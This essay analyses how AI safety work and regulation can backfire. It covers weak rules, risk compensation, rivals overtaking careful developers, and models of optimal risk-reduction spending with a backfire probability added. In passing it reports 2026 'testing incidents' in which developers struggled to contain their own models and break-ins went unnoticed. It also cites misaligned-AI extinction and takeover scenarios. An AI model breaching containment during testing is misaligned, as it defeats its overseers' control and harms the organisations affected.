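*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which weak AI rules can make AI less safe. The study first appeared as a preprint, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2026.

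In the model, a "generalist" firm builds a general-purpose AI system and a "specialist" firm adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The firms agree on how to split the revenue, the generalist invests in safety, and the specialist then invests further. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety, and each firm's cost rises with the square of its own contribution to safety. Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

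Suppose the firms split revenue evenly and all the cost and revenue parameters equal 1. Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25 and the product's safety is 0.5. Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The generalist can stop investing, because the specialist would rather make the whole investment than lose the product. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The generalist's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, while the specialist's drops from 0.19 to almost nothing.

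The model's formulas give the result for any minimum level on the specialist alone, if the even split stays fixed.

| Required safety level | Final safety |
|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | 0.5, as without regulation |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | Falls to the required level |
| 0.5 to 2 | Rises to the required level |
| Above 2 | The firms abandon the product |

The worst case is a requirement just above 0.375, which lowers safety by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get some of the revenue, some requirement below the unregulated level backfires. Putting requirements on both firms can avoid this. With a minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and both firms earn more than without regulation. The firms could not have reached this outcome by a simple promise, because the specialist would have gained by cutting its contribution once the generalist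 had invested.

More complicated simulations, in which firms invest in performance as well as safety, show the same pattern. In one simulation with three specialists, a requirement on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. Adding a requirement on the generalist removed the backfire.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer defines a weak rule as one that demands no more safety than the firms would have provided anyway. The model assumes strict penalties, so every firm that stays in the market complies, and the model does not cover a demanding rule that nobody enforces. Lax enforcement should reduce this kind of backfire, because the generalist can safely cut its own effort only if it expects the specialist to make up the difference.

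Laufer also says that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The EU AI Act, for instance, puts duties on both kinds of firm. A limitation that matters more for catastrophic risk is that firms in the model invest in safety because customers pay for it, but most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers. If safety brought in no revenue, the firms would make no voluntary effort for a minimum safety requirement to displace, so the requirement could not reduce safety.

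Still, a model like this is useful for estimating π because it shows which cases are harmful. If a regulator chose a level at random between 0 and 1, the rule would have some effect 62.5 percent of the time, and a fifth of those effects would be harmful (π = 0.2). The average harm would be a quarter of the average gain (r = 0.25), so the net factor would be 0.75. But regulators do not choose at random, and a common compromise is to write existing industry practice into law, perhaps with a little slack. In this model, rules on specialists backfire at those levels.

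Weak rules might also affect what legislators do next. A weak law might make stronger ones seem less radical, or it might persuade people that the problem is already solved. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026) finds the evidence for both effects unclear. Dickens, who wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, adds that supporting a weak bill need not crowd out a stronger one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, were not competing with stronger bills.

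### Safety spent on speed

A developer that has made its system safer may decide that it can now release a more powerful one. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. The release counts as backfire only if it adds more risk than the safety work removed, just as the extra driving that fuel economy standards encourage counts only if it uses more fuel than the standards save.

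A simple model shows how that could happen. Let C be the capability of the system a developer releases and S the amount of safety work behind it. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. Compared with not releasing the system, the developer gains C if catastrophe is avoided and loses 1 if it isn't. It therefore chooses C to maximise (C + 1)e^(−C/S), which gives C = S − 1, or no release if S is 1 or less.

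| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if C were fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 63% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 22% |
| 8 | 7 | 58% | 12% |

Each doubling of safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because the developer responds by increasing capability enough to more than offset the gain in safety. Similarly, if aeroplanes had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would have flown and there would have been fewer crashes.

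The model is an extreme case because it assumes that the developer judges the risk correctly, adjusts immediately and can always gain more by adding capability. If extra capability had no value above C = 1, the last column would apply once S reached 2, and further safety work would reduce the risk. This is roughly what happened with airliners, since flying recklessly would save passengers only a little time and money. AI developers probably have much more to gain from added capability. But a developer that would release on the same date whatever the risk has no reason to compensate, and we can't use the model to estimate how strongly real companies respond.

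The effect is worse when the safety gain is partly an illusion. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent AI safety funder who now works at Anthropic, gave the example of alignment research in an October 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Extracts appear in *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about backfire. He said a promising technique might give people a false sense of security, so that they move on to other things too early, or might draw them away from a different approach that would have worked. A related argument is that safety work can make later failures larger by preventing the small ones.

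Safety work can also speed up AI without changing anyone's attitude to risk. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. This makes models better behaved, but also more useful. The list also reports that people now raise the same worry about research into models' inner workings and about capability tests. Safety advocates also contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That history suggests backfire, but concluding that it was one requires a view on who would otherwise have built advanced AI, and how carefully.

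### Solving only the visible problems

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, makes a related argument in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*. He calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure or commonly overlooked. Leaders are unlikely to release a system with an unsolved problem they can see, but may well release one whose remaining problems they can't see. Solving a legible problem therefore leads to an earlier release and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value.

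Suppose a system has one visible flaw and one hidden flaw, and each year researchers have a 10 percent chance of finding and fixing the hidden one. If the visible flaw delays release for four years, the hidden flaw has a 66 percent chance of still being there at release. A programme that fixes the visible flaw in three years, and so brings release forward by a year, raises that chance to 73 percent. But if competition would have forced a release after three years anyway, the programme removes the visible flaw without making the hidden one more likely to remain.

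The argument therefore depends on whether visible problems delay releases. Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 fits Dai's assumption on a small scale. After the testing incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and some of its riskier training, then resumed most of this work after adding new safeguards. But these pauses lasted weeks and affected training and testing, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would hold back a finished product for years.

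Legibility is also a matter of degree, and research on a partly understood problem may make leaders notice it. The argument is most useful for comparing projects. It favours showing leaders a problem they have missed over refining the solution to one that every company already takes seriously.

### Rivals, concentrated power and the slowdown debate

Two further ways an intervention could backfire dominated the debate in September 2026 over whether to slow AI development. By mid-September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

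The case for a slowdown is that competition gives each company a reason to cut corners on safety, since a company that takes extra time risks losing ground to one that does not. In August, Anthropic distinguished between one company slowing down and the whole industry doing so, and called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. The testing incidents strengthened the case for a slowdown because they showed that leading developers had trouble containing their own models.

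In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, Matthew Petti of Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that would-be regulators, including AI executives, would leave AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. He thinks banning uncontrolled research would stop the public from understanding the state of AI and building defences against its misuse.

Others worry that careful developers would fall behind. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* extends this worry to safety research. Without regulation, adopting a new safety technique is optional, so cautious companies adopt it and slow down while reckless ones do not. Since a lead in AI tends to grow, the most advanced developer may then be a more reckless one. This argument assumes that safety techniques slow developers down. A technique that also made models more reliable could spread without regulation, although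 it would then raise the problem of speeding up capabilities.

The evidence on whether rivals overtake careful developers who slow down is mixed. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew them for everyone. A few weeks later, according to Fast Company Middle East, the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and then published its weights, the numbers needed to run it. Rivals kept moving, but this doesn't show that the restriction helped them. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* leaves the slowing of careful developers off its main list, partly because Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-minded, has taken the lead. That counts against the claim that caution always loses, but it is weaker evidence about a long pause, which could use up any lead.

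Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in a November 2025 interview excerpted in *Quotes* that people worried about losing control of AI often prefer a small number of developers, because a few companies can coordinate more easily and are easier to regulate. But if the plan succeeds, a very small group holds an extremely powerful technology, which Toner thinks has historically gone badly. Karnofsky similarly argues that giving governments the option to intervene is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in office when they use it.

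Toner's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, notes that informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1 to 50 percent and favour different policies as a result. As an example of the added-harm case, suppose a plan to centralise AI development would remove a fifth of the loss-of-control risk but add a risk of one percentage point of an equally bad dictatorship. Ignoring its cost, the plan breaks even at a baseline risk of 5 percent. Someone who starts from 50 percent would expect it to cut the total risk by 9 points, while someone who starts from 0.1 percent would expect it to raise the total by almost a full point.

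The two main objections to a slowdown apply to different versions of it. If a few companies pause voluntarily, nobody gains new powers, but rivals can overtake them. A pause that binds everyone solves that problem but requires an authority strong enough to inspect and punish AI developers. An analyst should therefore specify who takes part and who enforces the pause before estimating how likely it is to backfire, and should not count both risks in full against the same proposal.

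### Three completed records

The table shows the main route to backfire for each of three measures. The probabilities and sizes are again invented to show the method. The last row gives each measure the same cost and assumed efficacy as the $10 billion programme, whose threshold without backfire was 1 percent.

| | Technical safety programme | Weakly enforced rule | Pause by some developers |
|---|---|---|---|
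| Route | Developers spend the added safety on speed | People trust a rule that firms ignore | A less careful rival takes the lead |
| Condition | Safety problems are delaying release | Officials and customers do not check compliance | A rival is close behind |
| Chance of condition | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of net harm if it holds | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Backfire probability (π) | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
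| Relative harm (r) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Scaling | With baseline risk | With baseline risk | Mostly with baseline risk |
| Linked routes | False assurance; hidden problems left unsolved | Less demand for a stronger law | Rivals set the industry's standards |
| Net factor | 0.775 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Break-even probability | 1.3% | 1.7% | 10% |

For the technical programme, the 30 percent figure covers only cases in which the extra speed does more damage than the safety work prevents. If moving faster cancels only half of the safety gain, the analyst should record a smaller benefit rather than a backfire. All the linked routes for this programme depend on developers believing their system has become safe enough to release.

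The rule does harm only if people relax because of it. A regulator could reduce that danger by publishing how many firms comply, even if it lacks the staff to punish those that don't. The harm from the pause grows mainly with the baseline risk, because it matters little who builds advanced AI first if the technology is not very dangerous. If the pause also increased the chance of a war between rival states, the analyst should add that risk separately, as a fixed amount.

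A full estimate would add the other routes and work out the net effect in each combination of conditions. It should also let the baseline risk vary with those conditions, because close competition probably makes AI development more dangerous and a partial pause more likely to backfire.

### Putting a number on π

One source for the entries in the table is the record of other well-intentioned programmes. "Scared Straight" schemes took teenagers to meet prisoners to deter them from crime, but randomised trials found that the schemes increased offending. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats made heart-attack survivors more likely to die. That trial is a particularly useful warning for AI because doctors could see the heartbeats improving. An AI intervention might likewise improve scores on a safety test while raising the risk that the test was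 meant to track.

Analysts cannot estimate a rate from famous cases, however, because people remember those cases for being surprising. They need a complete set of comparable trials. Suppose that out of 100 programmes, 30 clearly helped, 10 clearly did harm and 60 had no detectable effect. Then π is 10 out of the 40 with a detectable effect, or 25 percent. This estimate is rough, because a standard statistical test will label about 2.5 percent of programmes with no effect as harmful and the same share as helpful, while small real harms will go unnoticed among the 60. Researchers may also be less willing to publish embarrassing results. The rate from social programmes may not apply to AI either, because an AI developer has competitors who gain from the intervention, while a teenager at risk of offending does not.

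The analyst can start from this rate and adjust it for what is known about the measure. At 25 percent, the odds of harm to help are 1 to 3. Suppose the measure binds only some competitors, and that this is three times as common among harmful measures as among helpful ones. The odds become 3 to 3, and π rises to 50 percent. The factor of three is a judgment, but stating it separately lets others dispute it.

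Expert judgment is the other main source, and the answers depend on how the organiser asks. Asking "could this policy backfire?" tends to produce stories rather than estimates, so it is better to specify the policy, its alternative and the time period, and then ask each expert for four numbers: the chance that the policy has any effect, the chance that the effect is harmful, and the average size of a helpful and of a harmful effect. The experts should answer privately first, so that the most senior person does not set the range. They can then compare reasons and revise their answers privately.

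Some organisers give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Nobody can check a forecast of the change in catastrophe risk, but organisers can check forecasts of many of the conditions it depends on. For example, experts can forecast whether a rival will match a leading model within six months, or what share of firms will comply with a new rule, and the organiser can see who was right within a year or so. This tests only part of an expert's estimate, because someone who forecasts the conditions well may still misjudge their effects.

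If experts agree on the assumed benefit, their answers should be combined by calculating each expert's net factor and then averaging the results. Suppose one expert says π is 0.1 and r is 1, and another says π is 0.5 and r is 3. Their net factors are 0.8 and −1, which average −0.1 and suggest slight harm. Averaging π and r separately gives 0.3 and 2, for a net factor of 0.1, so the measure seems slightly helpful. This second method ignores that the expert who thinks backfire is more likely also expects it to be worse.

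### Estimates for the whole field

Some people have estimated the chance that AI safety work as a whole does good. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Karnofsky as saying that the odds are worse than 51 to 49, and that they get closer to "50+ε%", just above even, as one takes more considerations into account. He still thinks AI safety is a great cause to work in. The post itself gives "maybe 60%" as the chance that the field has been net positive so far, but says this is not a properly considered view and could easily change.

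If r is 1, a 51 percent chance of doing good would raise the $10 billion programme's threshold from 1 percent to 50 percent, and a 60 percent chance would raise it to 5 percent. But neither the 51 percent nor the 60 percent should go into the calculation for a particular project.

Whether a field has helped or harmed overall is weak evidence about any one project in it. If 99 projects each reduce the risk by one unit and one project raises it by 150 units, the field has done net harm even though 99 percent of its projects helped. A field's net effect may depend on a few large events, such as the founding of a company, that are unrelated to the project under review. Past projects may also differ from new ones, which face different competitors and laws.

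Karnofsky's estimate also covers more than the risk of one catastrophe. He worries about the wrong people gaining power through AI, and even about the possibility that an AI takeover would turn out well. An analyst who defines the baseline risk as the chance of an AI takeover should not use a probability that covers all of these outcomes. Both estimates also leave out the relative harm, r. If r is above 1.5, even a 60 percent chance of doing good is not enough to break even.

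Karnofsky has spent years funding and doing this work, so his near-even odds are still a reason to distrust a backfire probability (π) close to zero. He gives those odds because he thinks people tend to overestimate how robustly good their own actions are. An analyst who estimates a π of 2 percent for a policy that affects several competing companies should be able to explain why it is so much safer than the rest of the field.

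### Where the estimates go wrong

A search for backfire easily becomes a list of harms alone. For the testing incidents, such a list would include the break-ins but not the improvements that followed. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which uncovered break-ins that at least two of the three affected organisations had not noticed. The analyst should look just as hard for indirect benefits, then check whether the efficacy figure already includes them.

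Another error is to treat linked routes as independent. Suppose a measure has three routes to harm, each with a 20 percent chance of occurring and each adding one unit of harm. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 49 percent. If a single cause triggers all three, the chance is only 20 percent, but the harm is three units. The expected harm is 0.6 units in both cases. The mistake comes from mixing the two cases. Multiplying the 49 percent from the first by the three units from the second gives an expected harm of almost 1.5 units, while multiplying 20 percent by one unit gives only 0.2.

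An intervention may also have effects that nobody has thought of. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* notes that every item on its list was already known several years ago, but doubts that the list is complete. *Quotes* raises the possibility of undiscovered benefits as well as harms. One way to allow for both is to set aside some probability that an unknown effect will decide the outcome, and to treat that effect as equally likely to be good or bad. If the known routes give a π of 0.2, a 10 percent allowance raises it to 0.23 and a 50 percent allowance raises it to 0.35. With r equal to 1, the net factor falls from 0.6 to 0.54 or 0.3, respectively.

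Even odds may be too generous if the measure's supporters have looked harder for benefits than for harms, because more of the harms will then remain undiscovered. The size of the allowance is also hard to defend. Some philosophers think unknown effects leave us clueless, in which case no single value of π would be justified.

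## Running the calculation on published models

The $10 billion programme is invented, so its thresholds show only how the arithmetic works. Economists and philanthropic researchers have published models of AI risk spending that have better-documented inputs. Two of these models exclude the possibility that the spending does harm, and adding it changes their results a good deal. Two others include it, but the modellers chose the values themselves.

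### Jones's model of optimal spending

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income a country should spend to lower the risk that AI kills everyone. A comparison with COVID-19 prompted the question. The United States gave up about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high.

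In the model, people give up some consumption each year for about ten years. At the end of that period, extinction either happens or doesn't. If they spend x, the probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the baseline risk, and φ is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove. The number α controls how quickly spending reduces the risk, and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Jones sets α through a more intuitive quantity, ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate.

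In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent and φ and ξ are both one half, so spending a year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75 percent. Jones values a life at $10 million, in line with US agencies, and gives no weight to future generations. Spending is optimal when the value of the consumption given up for the last dollar equals the value of the expected lives it saves. Optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

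Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

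### An apparent error in the cost

These spending figures look too high for the inputs. At $10 million a life, cutting everyone's chance of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 per person. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, with GDP at $85,000 per person, costs about $134,000 per person. In the introduction, Jones values removing the entire 1 percent risk at $100,000 per person, which is less than the baseline plan would spend to remove a third of it.

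The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The equation for optimal spending measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, so it counts only a tenth of the cost. With the full cost included, the first dollar spent in the baseline case yields about 42 cents of expected benefit, and optimal spending is zero. By a rough recalculation, optimal spending would also be zero in more than 80 percent of the simulated cases, compared with one third in Jones's results.

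The model is still useful. Counting ten times the cost has the same effect on the answer as assuming a tenth of the risk, so 15.8 percent is the correct answer for a baseline risk of 10 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though their estimates weren't limited to the next ten years. At a 1 percent risk, including one future generation in the way Jones suggests triples the value of survival and raises optimal spending from zero to 2.7 percent of GDP.

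### Adding backfire to Jones's model

The ranges for φ and ξ both start at zero, so none of the 10 million runs includes spending that raises the risk. Gilson attributes the runs with zero spending to either negligible risk or ineffective efforts.

To include harmful efforts, the analyst multiplies the marginal effect (the reduction in risk from one more dollar) by the net factor, 1 − π(1 + r). Multiplying φ or the baseline risk by the same number would have the same effect on spending, so two of Jones's published variations also give optimal spending with backfire. Halving the baseline risk, which is equivalent to a net factor of 0.5, reduces optimal spending to 8.3 percent. Lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.2, which is equivalent to a net factor of 0.4, reduces it to 5.9 percent.

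Jones did not calculate the effect of backfire. The next table gives solutions to Jones's equation with the net factor included, for backfires as large as successes (r = 1). The last two columns give the baseline risk below which no spending is worthwhile, first using Jones's equation as published, then counting all ten years of cost.

| Backfire probability (π) | Net factor | Optimal spending (% of GDP) | Break-even risk, as published | Break-even risk, full cost |
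|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15.8 | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 13.4 | 0.30% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 0.39% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 0.59% | 5.9% |
| 0.35 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.79% | 7.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.4% | 24% |

The spending column applies to a baseline risk of 1 percent in the published equation, or 10 percent with the full cost.

Jones provides a shortcut for finding where spending stops. In the baseline case, the lives threatened by the removable part of the risk are valued at 0.6 of a year's GDP. Multiplying this by ξ and by the number of years gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3, and some spending is worthwhile as long as the product is above 1. With backfire, the 3 is multiplied by the net factor, so some spending is worthwhile only if the net factor is above one third. If r is 1, spending stops once π reaches one third.

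The shortcut is slightly too strict because it uses ξ, which is 0.5, in place of −ln(1 − ξ), which is 0.69. With the exact coefficient, the product is about 4.2 and spending stops at a π of about 0.38. Spending stops at about 0.25 if a backfire does twice as much harm as a success does good, and at about 0.51 if it does half as much.

Backfire also makes overspending more dangerous. If a government spends the recommended 15.8 percent of GDP but π is actually 0.3, the expected benefit is only 40 percent of what the government assumed. That doesn't cover the lost consumption, so the country would have done better to spend nothing. It would still have gained from spending 5.9 percent.

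The simulation results change less abruptly because the inputs vary so much. If every run in Jones's main simulation had a π of 0.3 and an r of 1, the share with zero spending would rise from a third to about half. When Jones let the baseline risk go as high as 10 percent, average spending rose to 20.7 percent. A π of 0.4 would bring it back down to 8.1 percent, because a net factor of one fifth exactly offsets a risk five times as high.

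Letting φ take negative values and running the simulation again would hide most of the harm, because Jones finds the best level of spending separately for each run, as if the government knew that run's inputs. In a run where spending raises the risk, such a government would spend nothing and do no damage. Suppose the effect is harmful in 30 percent of runs and otherwise matches the baseline case. Averaging the separate answers gives 70 percent of 15.8, or 11.1 percent of GDP. But a real government has to choose before it knows whether its programme will help, and its best choice is 5.9 percent. At even odds, the average of the separate answers is still 7.9 percent, while the best choice is zero. The analyst should therefore average the effects across runs before finding the best level of spending.

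### The price of certain safety

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates how much people would pay to escape the risk altogether. In the model, a planner acts for all of humanity and faces two risks from an AI that can do every job better than people. The first is a 1 percent chance that the AI is misaligned and kills everyone at once. The second is a 1 percent chance that an AI that starts out well behaved, but that nobody can correct, causes extinction 50 years later. The planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid both risks.

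That payment is for the complete and certain removal of the two risks, which corresponds to an efficacy of 1 and a backfire probability of zero. It is therefore the most the planner would pay for a perfect measure, and nobody is offering one. Growiec and Prettner have no term for how much risk a real programme would remove. They don't need one to answer their question, but a government would need one to set a budget.

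Their formula makes it easy to estimate what an imperfect programme would be worth, because the payment for a small reduction in risk is roughly proportional to the reduction. This follows from their assumption that a given percentage rise in consumption is worth the same however rich people are. Across the growth rates and discount rates they try, the lowest payment for removing both risks is about 12 percent of consumption. A programme that would remove a tenth of each risk if every effect helped is then worth about 1.3 percent. If r is 1, the programme is worth about 0.5 percent when π is 0.3 and nothing once π reaches 0.5.

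Half a percent of the world's consumption is still far more than anyone spends on AI safety, so Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that current efforts are too small could still hold after the correction. But it also depends on extra money producing a net reduction in risk, and a high willingness to pay for safety does not show that a particular programme would achieve that.

### A model with backfire built in

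The cost-effectiveness tool from Rethink Priorities asks users for the chance of harm directly. It comes with placeholder values, which users can change. For a very large project against AI misalignment, with a budget of $8 billion to $28 billion, the placeholders are:

- a 97.3 percent chance that the project has no effect on the risk
- if it has an effect, a 70 percent chance that it lowers the risk and a 30 percent chance that it raises it
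- a harmful effect 30 percent as large as a helpful one

With π = 0.3 and r = 0.3, the net factor is 1 − 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.61. An analyst who accepted the other placeholders but ignored backfire would overstate the project's benefit by 64 percent. The break-even probability should be 1.64 times that analyst's figure.

The chance of having no effect matters more for the size of the result than the chance of backfire does. Only 2.7 percent of such projects change the risk at all, and doubling that figure would double the expected benefit, a bigger improvement than eliminating backfire. Some people find 2.7 percent implausibly low for a project with a budget of at least $8 billion. The expected effect would become negative only if π rose from 30 to 77 percent, or r from 0.3 to about 2.3.

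In more than 99.6 percent of the tool's simulated histories, the project makes no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. This share is higher than 97.3 percent because a project can change the risk without changing the outcome. If it lowers the risk from 5 to 4.9 percent, humanity survives with or without the project in 95 percent of histories and dies out either way in 4.9 percent. The project changes the outcome only in the remaining 0.1 percent.

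Rethink Priorities finds that when users extend the model far into the future, the result depends most on how long humanity survives and how fast it spreads through space, and comparatively little on the value of individual lives. Survival time and speed of expansion multiply the project's expected effect, so a larger future makes a project with a positive net factor more valuable and one with a negative net factor more harmful.

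In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations among other charitable funds, including one for AI safety, with the help of a newer model that also allows for backfire. Its researchers simulate a range of results for each fund and reduce that range to a single score. As Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains, the model assumes that each fund achieves less per dollar as it receives more money. But the model does not distinguish between a fund that becomes less likely to succeed as it grows and one that becomes more likely to backfire.

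In Jones's model, with π at 0.3 and r at 1, optimal spending is 5.9 percent of GDP if help and harm level off together as spending grows. It drops to 3.4 percent if help levels off but every extra dollar adds as much expected harm as the first. AI policy could plausibly fit the second case, since the best proposals attract money first while each additional campaign can still provoke opponents. Rethink Priorities notes that one bad intervention can damage related work, and considers this a particular concern for AI funders trying to influence the same governments.

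### Duffy's twelve scenarios

Laura Duffy's 2023 model, which provided an earlier check on the net factor, counts only human lives over the next 120 to 180 years. Its results are in years of healthy life gained per $1,000. The table shows the four inputs and the result for eight of the twelve scenarios, with donating anti-malaria bed nets for comparison.

| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Backfire probability (π) | Relative harm (r) | Basis points of risk removed per $1 billion, if good | Healthy life-years per $1,000 |
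|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% | 0.1–1 | 0.5–5 | 13 |
| 3 | 90% | 45% | 0.1–0.6 | 0.5–5 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 10% | 0.1–0.6 | 0.5–5 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 45% | 0.1–0.6 | 1–10 | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 10% | 0.1–0.6 | 1–10 | 374 |
| 8 | 90% | 45% | 0.1–0.6 | 5–15 | 422 |
| 7 | 90% | 10% | 0.1–0.6 | 5–15 | 844 |
| 11 | 90% | 10% | 0.1–0.6 | 500–1,000 | 67,125 |
| Malaria nets | | | | | 19.1 |

Scenarios 3 and 4 differ only in the backfire probability. At 10 percent, the project does almost ten times as much good per dollar as malaria nets, and at 45 percent it does less than five times as much. Both figures are averages for a risk-neutral donor. Duffy also scored the scenarios for donors who dislike the chance of doing harm, and scenario 3 fares much worse on some of those measures.

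The ratio of 88 to 188 is 0.47, close to the 0.45 that the formula gives with r at 0.35, the middle of its range. An r of 0.32 would match the published ratio. Two other pairs of scenarios also differ only in π, and their ratios are 0.53 (scenarios 5 and 6) and 0.50 (scenarios 8 and 7). All three pairs should have the same ratio, so some of the variation is probably noise from the simulation. The formula's value is slightly below all three ratios, perhaps because the average r in the simulations was below the middle of the range.

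If r is 0.32, a version of scenarios 3 and 4 without backfire would yield about 217 healthy life-years per $1,000. If r were 1 in scenario 3, a value Duffy did not use, the net factor would be 0.1 and the project would yield about 22 life-years, roughly the same as malaria nets. Scenario 3's advantage over malaria nets therefore depends on assuming that a failed project does only about a third as much harm as a successful one does good.

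Backfire seems to determine whether the project in scenario 1 does better than the nets. Without backfire, the project would yield about 43 life-years and do better. With r at the middle of its wider range, the net factor is about 0.3, so the project yields 13 life-years and does worse.

Duffy also scores each scenario for plausibility, and treats a low chance of backfire as a favourable assumption that makes a scenario less plausible. This is sensible because modellers can easily make a project look good by assuming it is safe. Duffy calls scenarios 10 to 12 implausible, mainly because they assume enormous reductions in risk for the money. Individual projects can backfire in the simulations, but Duffy acknowledges that all twelve scenarios have a positive expected effect, so the inputs exclude any scenario in which the project raises the risk on average.

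### Where the inputs come from

Each model combines inputs from data or surveys with inputs the modeller chose. The last column of the table shows which input changes the result most when the modellers vary their own assumptions.

| Model | From data or surveys | Chosen by the modeller | Largest effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Value of a life, income per person | φ, ξ, length of the period | Counting one future generation raises spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP |
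| Growiec and Prettner | Past economic growth, growth in computing power | Both 1% risks, their complete removal | More patience raises the payment from 20% to 98% of consumption, at the fastest growth rate |
| Rethink Priorities' 2023 tool | Cost-effectiveness of health charities | Chance of any effect, π, r | Length of humanity's future and speed of expansion |
| Duffy | Burden of malaria | Chance of any effect, π, r | Basis points per $1 billion raise the yield from 188 to 67,125 life-years |

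The baseline risk in Jones's model falls between the two middle columns. Jones drew on surveys of researchers but deliberately chose a cautious figure of 1 percent. Basis points per billion dollars are a similar case. According to Clatterbuck, researchers surveyed typically estimate that an effective project removes between 0.1 and 10 basis points per billion dollars. These estimates are still opinions, and the top of the range is 100 times the bottom. Changing π from 45 to 10 percent in Duffy's model only about doubles the result.

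On those numbers, a researcher who wanted a more accurate estimate would study the size of the benefit first and the chance of backfire second. This is reasonable when the net factor is well above zero, as it is with a π of 0.1. But the net factor also determines whether there is any benefit. In Jones's model, raising π from 0 to 0.38 takes optimal spending from 15.8 percent to zero, while none of the single changes that Jones tests brings it below 5 percent. In Duffy's scenario 3, raising r from 0.32 to 1.22 eliminates the benefit, and increasing the number of basis points could not restore it.

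None of these models takes π or r from observed results. The 30 percent in Rethink Priorities' tool is a placeholder, Duffy describes many of the parameters as guesses or considered judgments, and the other two models implicitly set π to zero.

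## Testing whether rare, severe harms decide the result

The published models that include backfire start with the assumption that a backfire does no more harm than a success does good. But a measure might also have a small chance of doing enormous harm, and that chance alone can determine the result.

With a 70 percent chance of helping and a 30 percent chance of doing equal harm, the $10 billion programme has a net factor of 0.4 and a threshold of 2.5 percent. Suppose that one of those 30 percentage points is really a harm 30 times as large. The net factor becomes

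0.70 − 0.29 − (0.01 × 30) = 0.11

and the threshold rises to about 9 percent. If the severe harm is 50 times as large, the net factor is −0.09 and no baseline risk justifies the programme.

Rare, large benefits have the opposite effect. If one percentage point of the chance of ordinary help is instead a chance of help 50 times as large, the threshold goes back to 2.5 percent.

| Ordinary help | Large help | Ordinary harm | Large harm | Net factor | Break-even probability |
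|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | none | 30% | none | 0.4 | 2.5% |
| 70% | none | 29% | 1%, 30 times as large | 0.11 | 9% |
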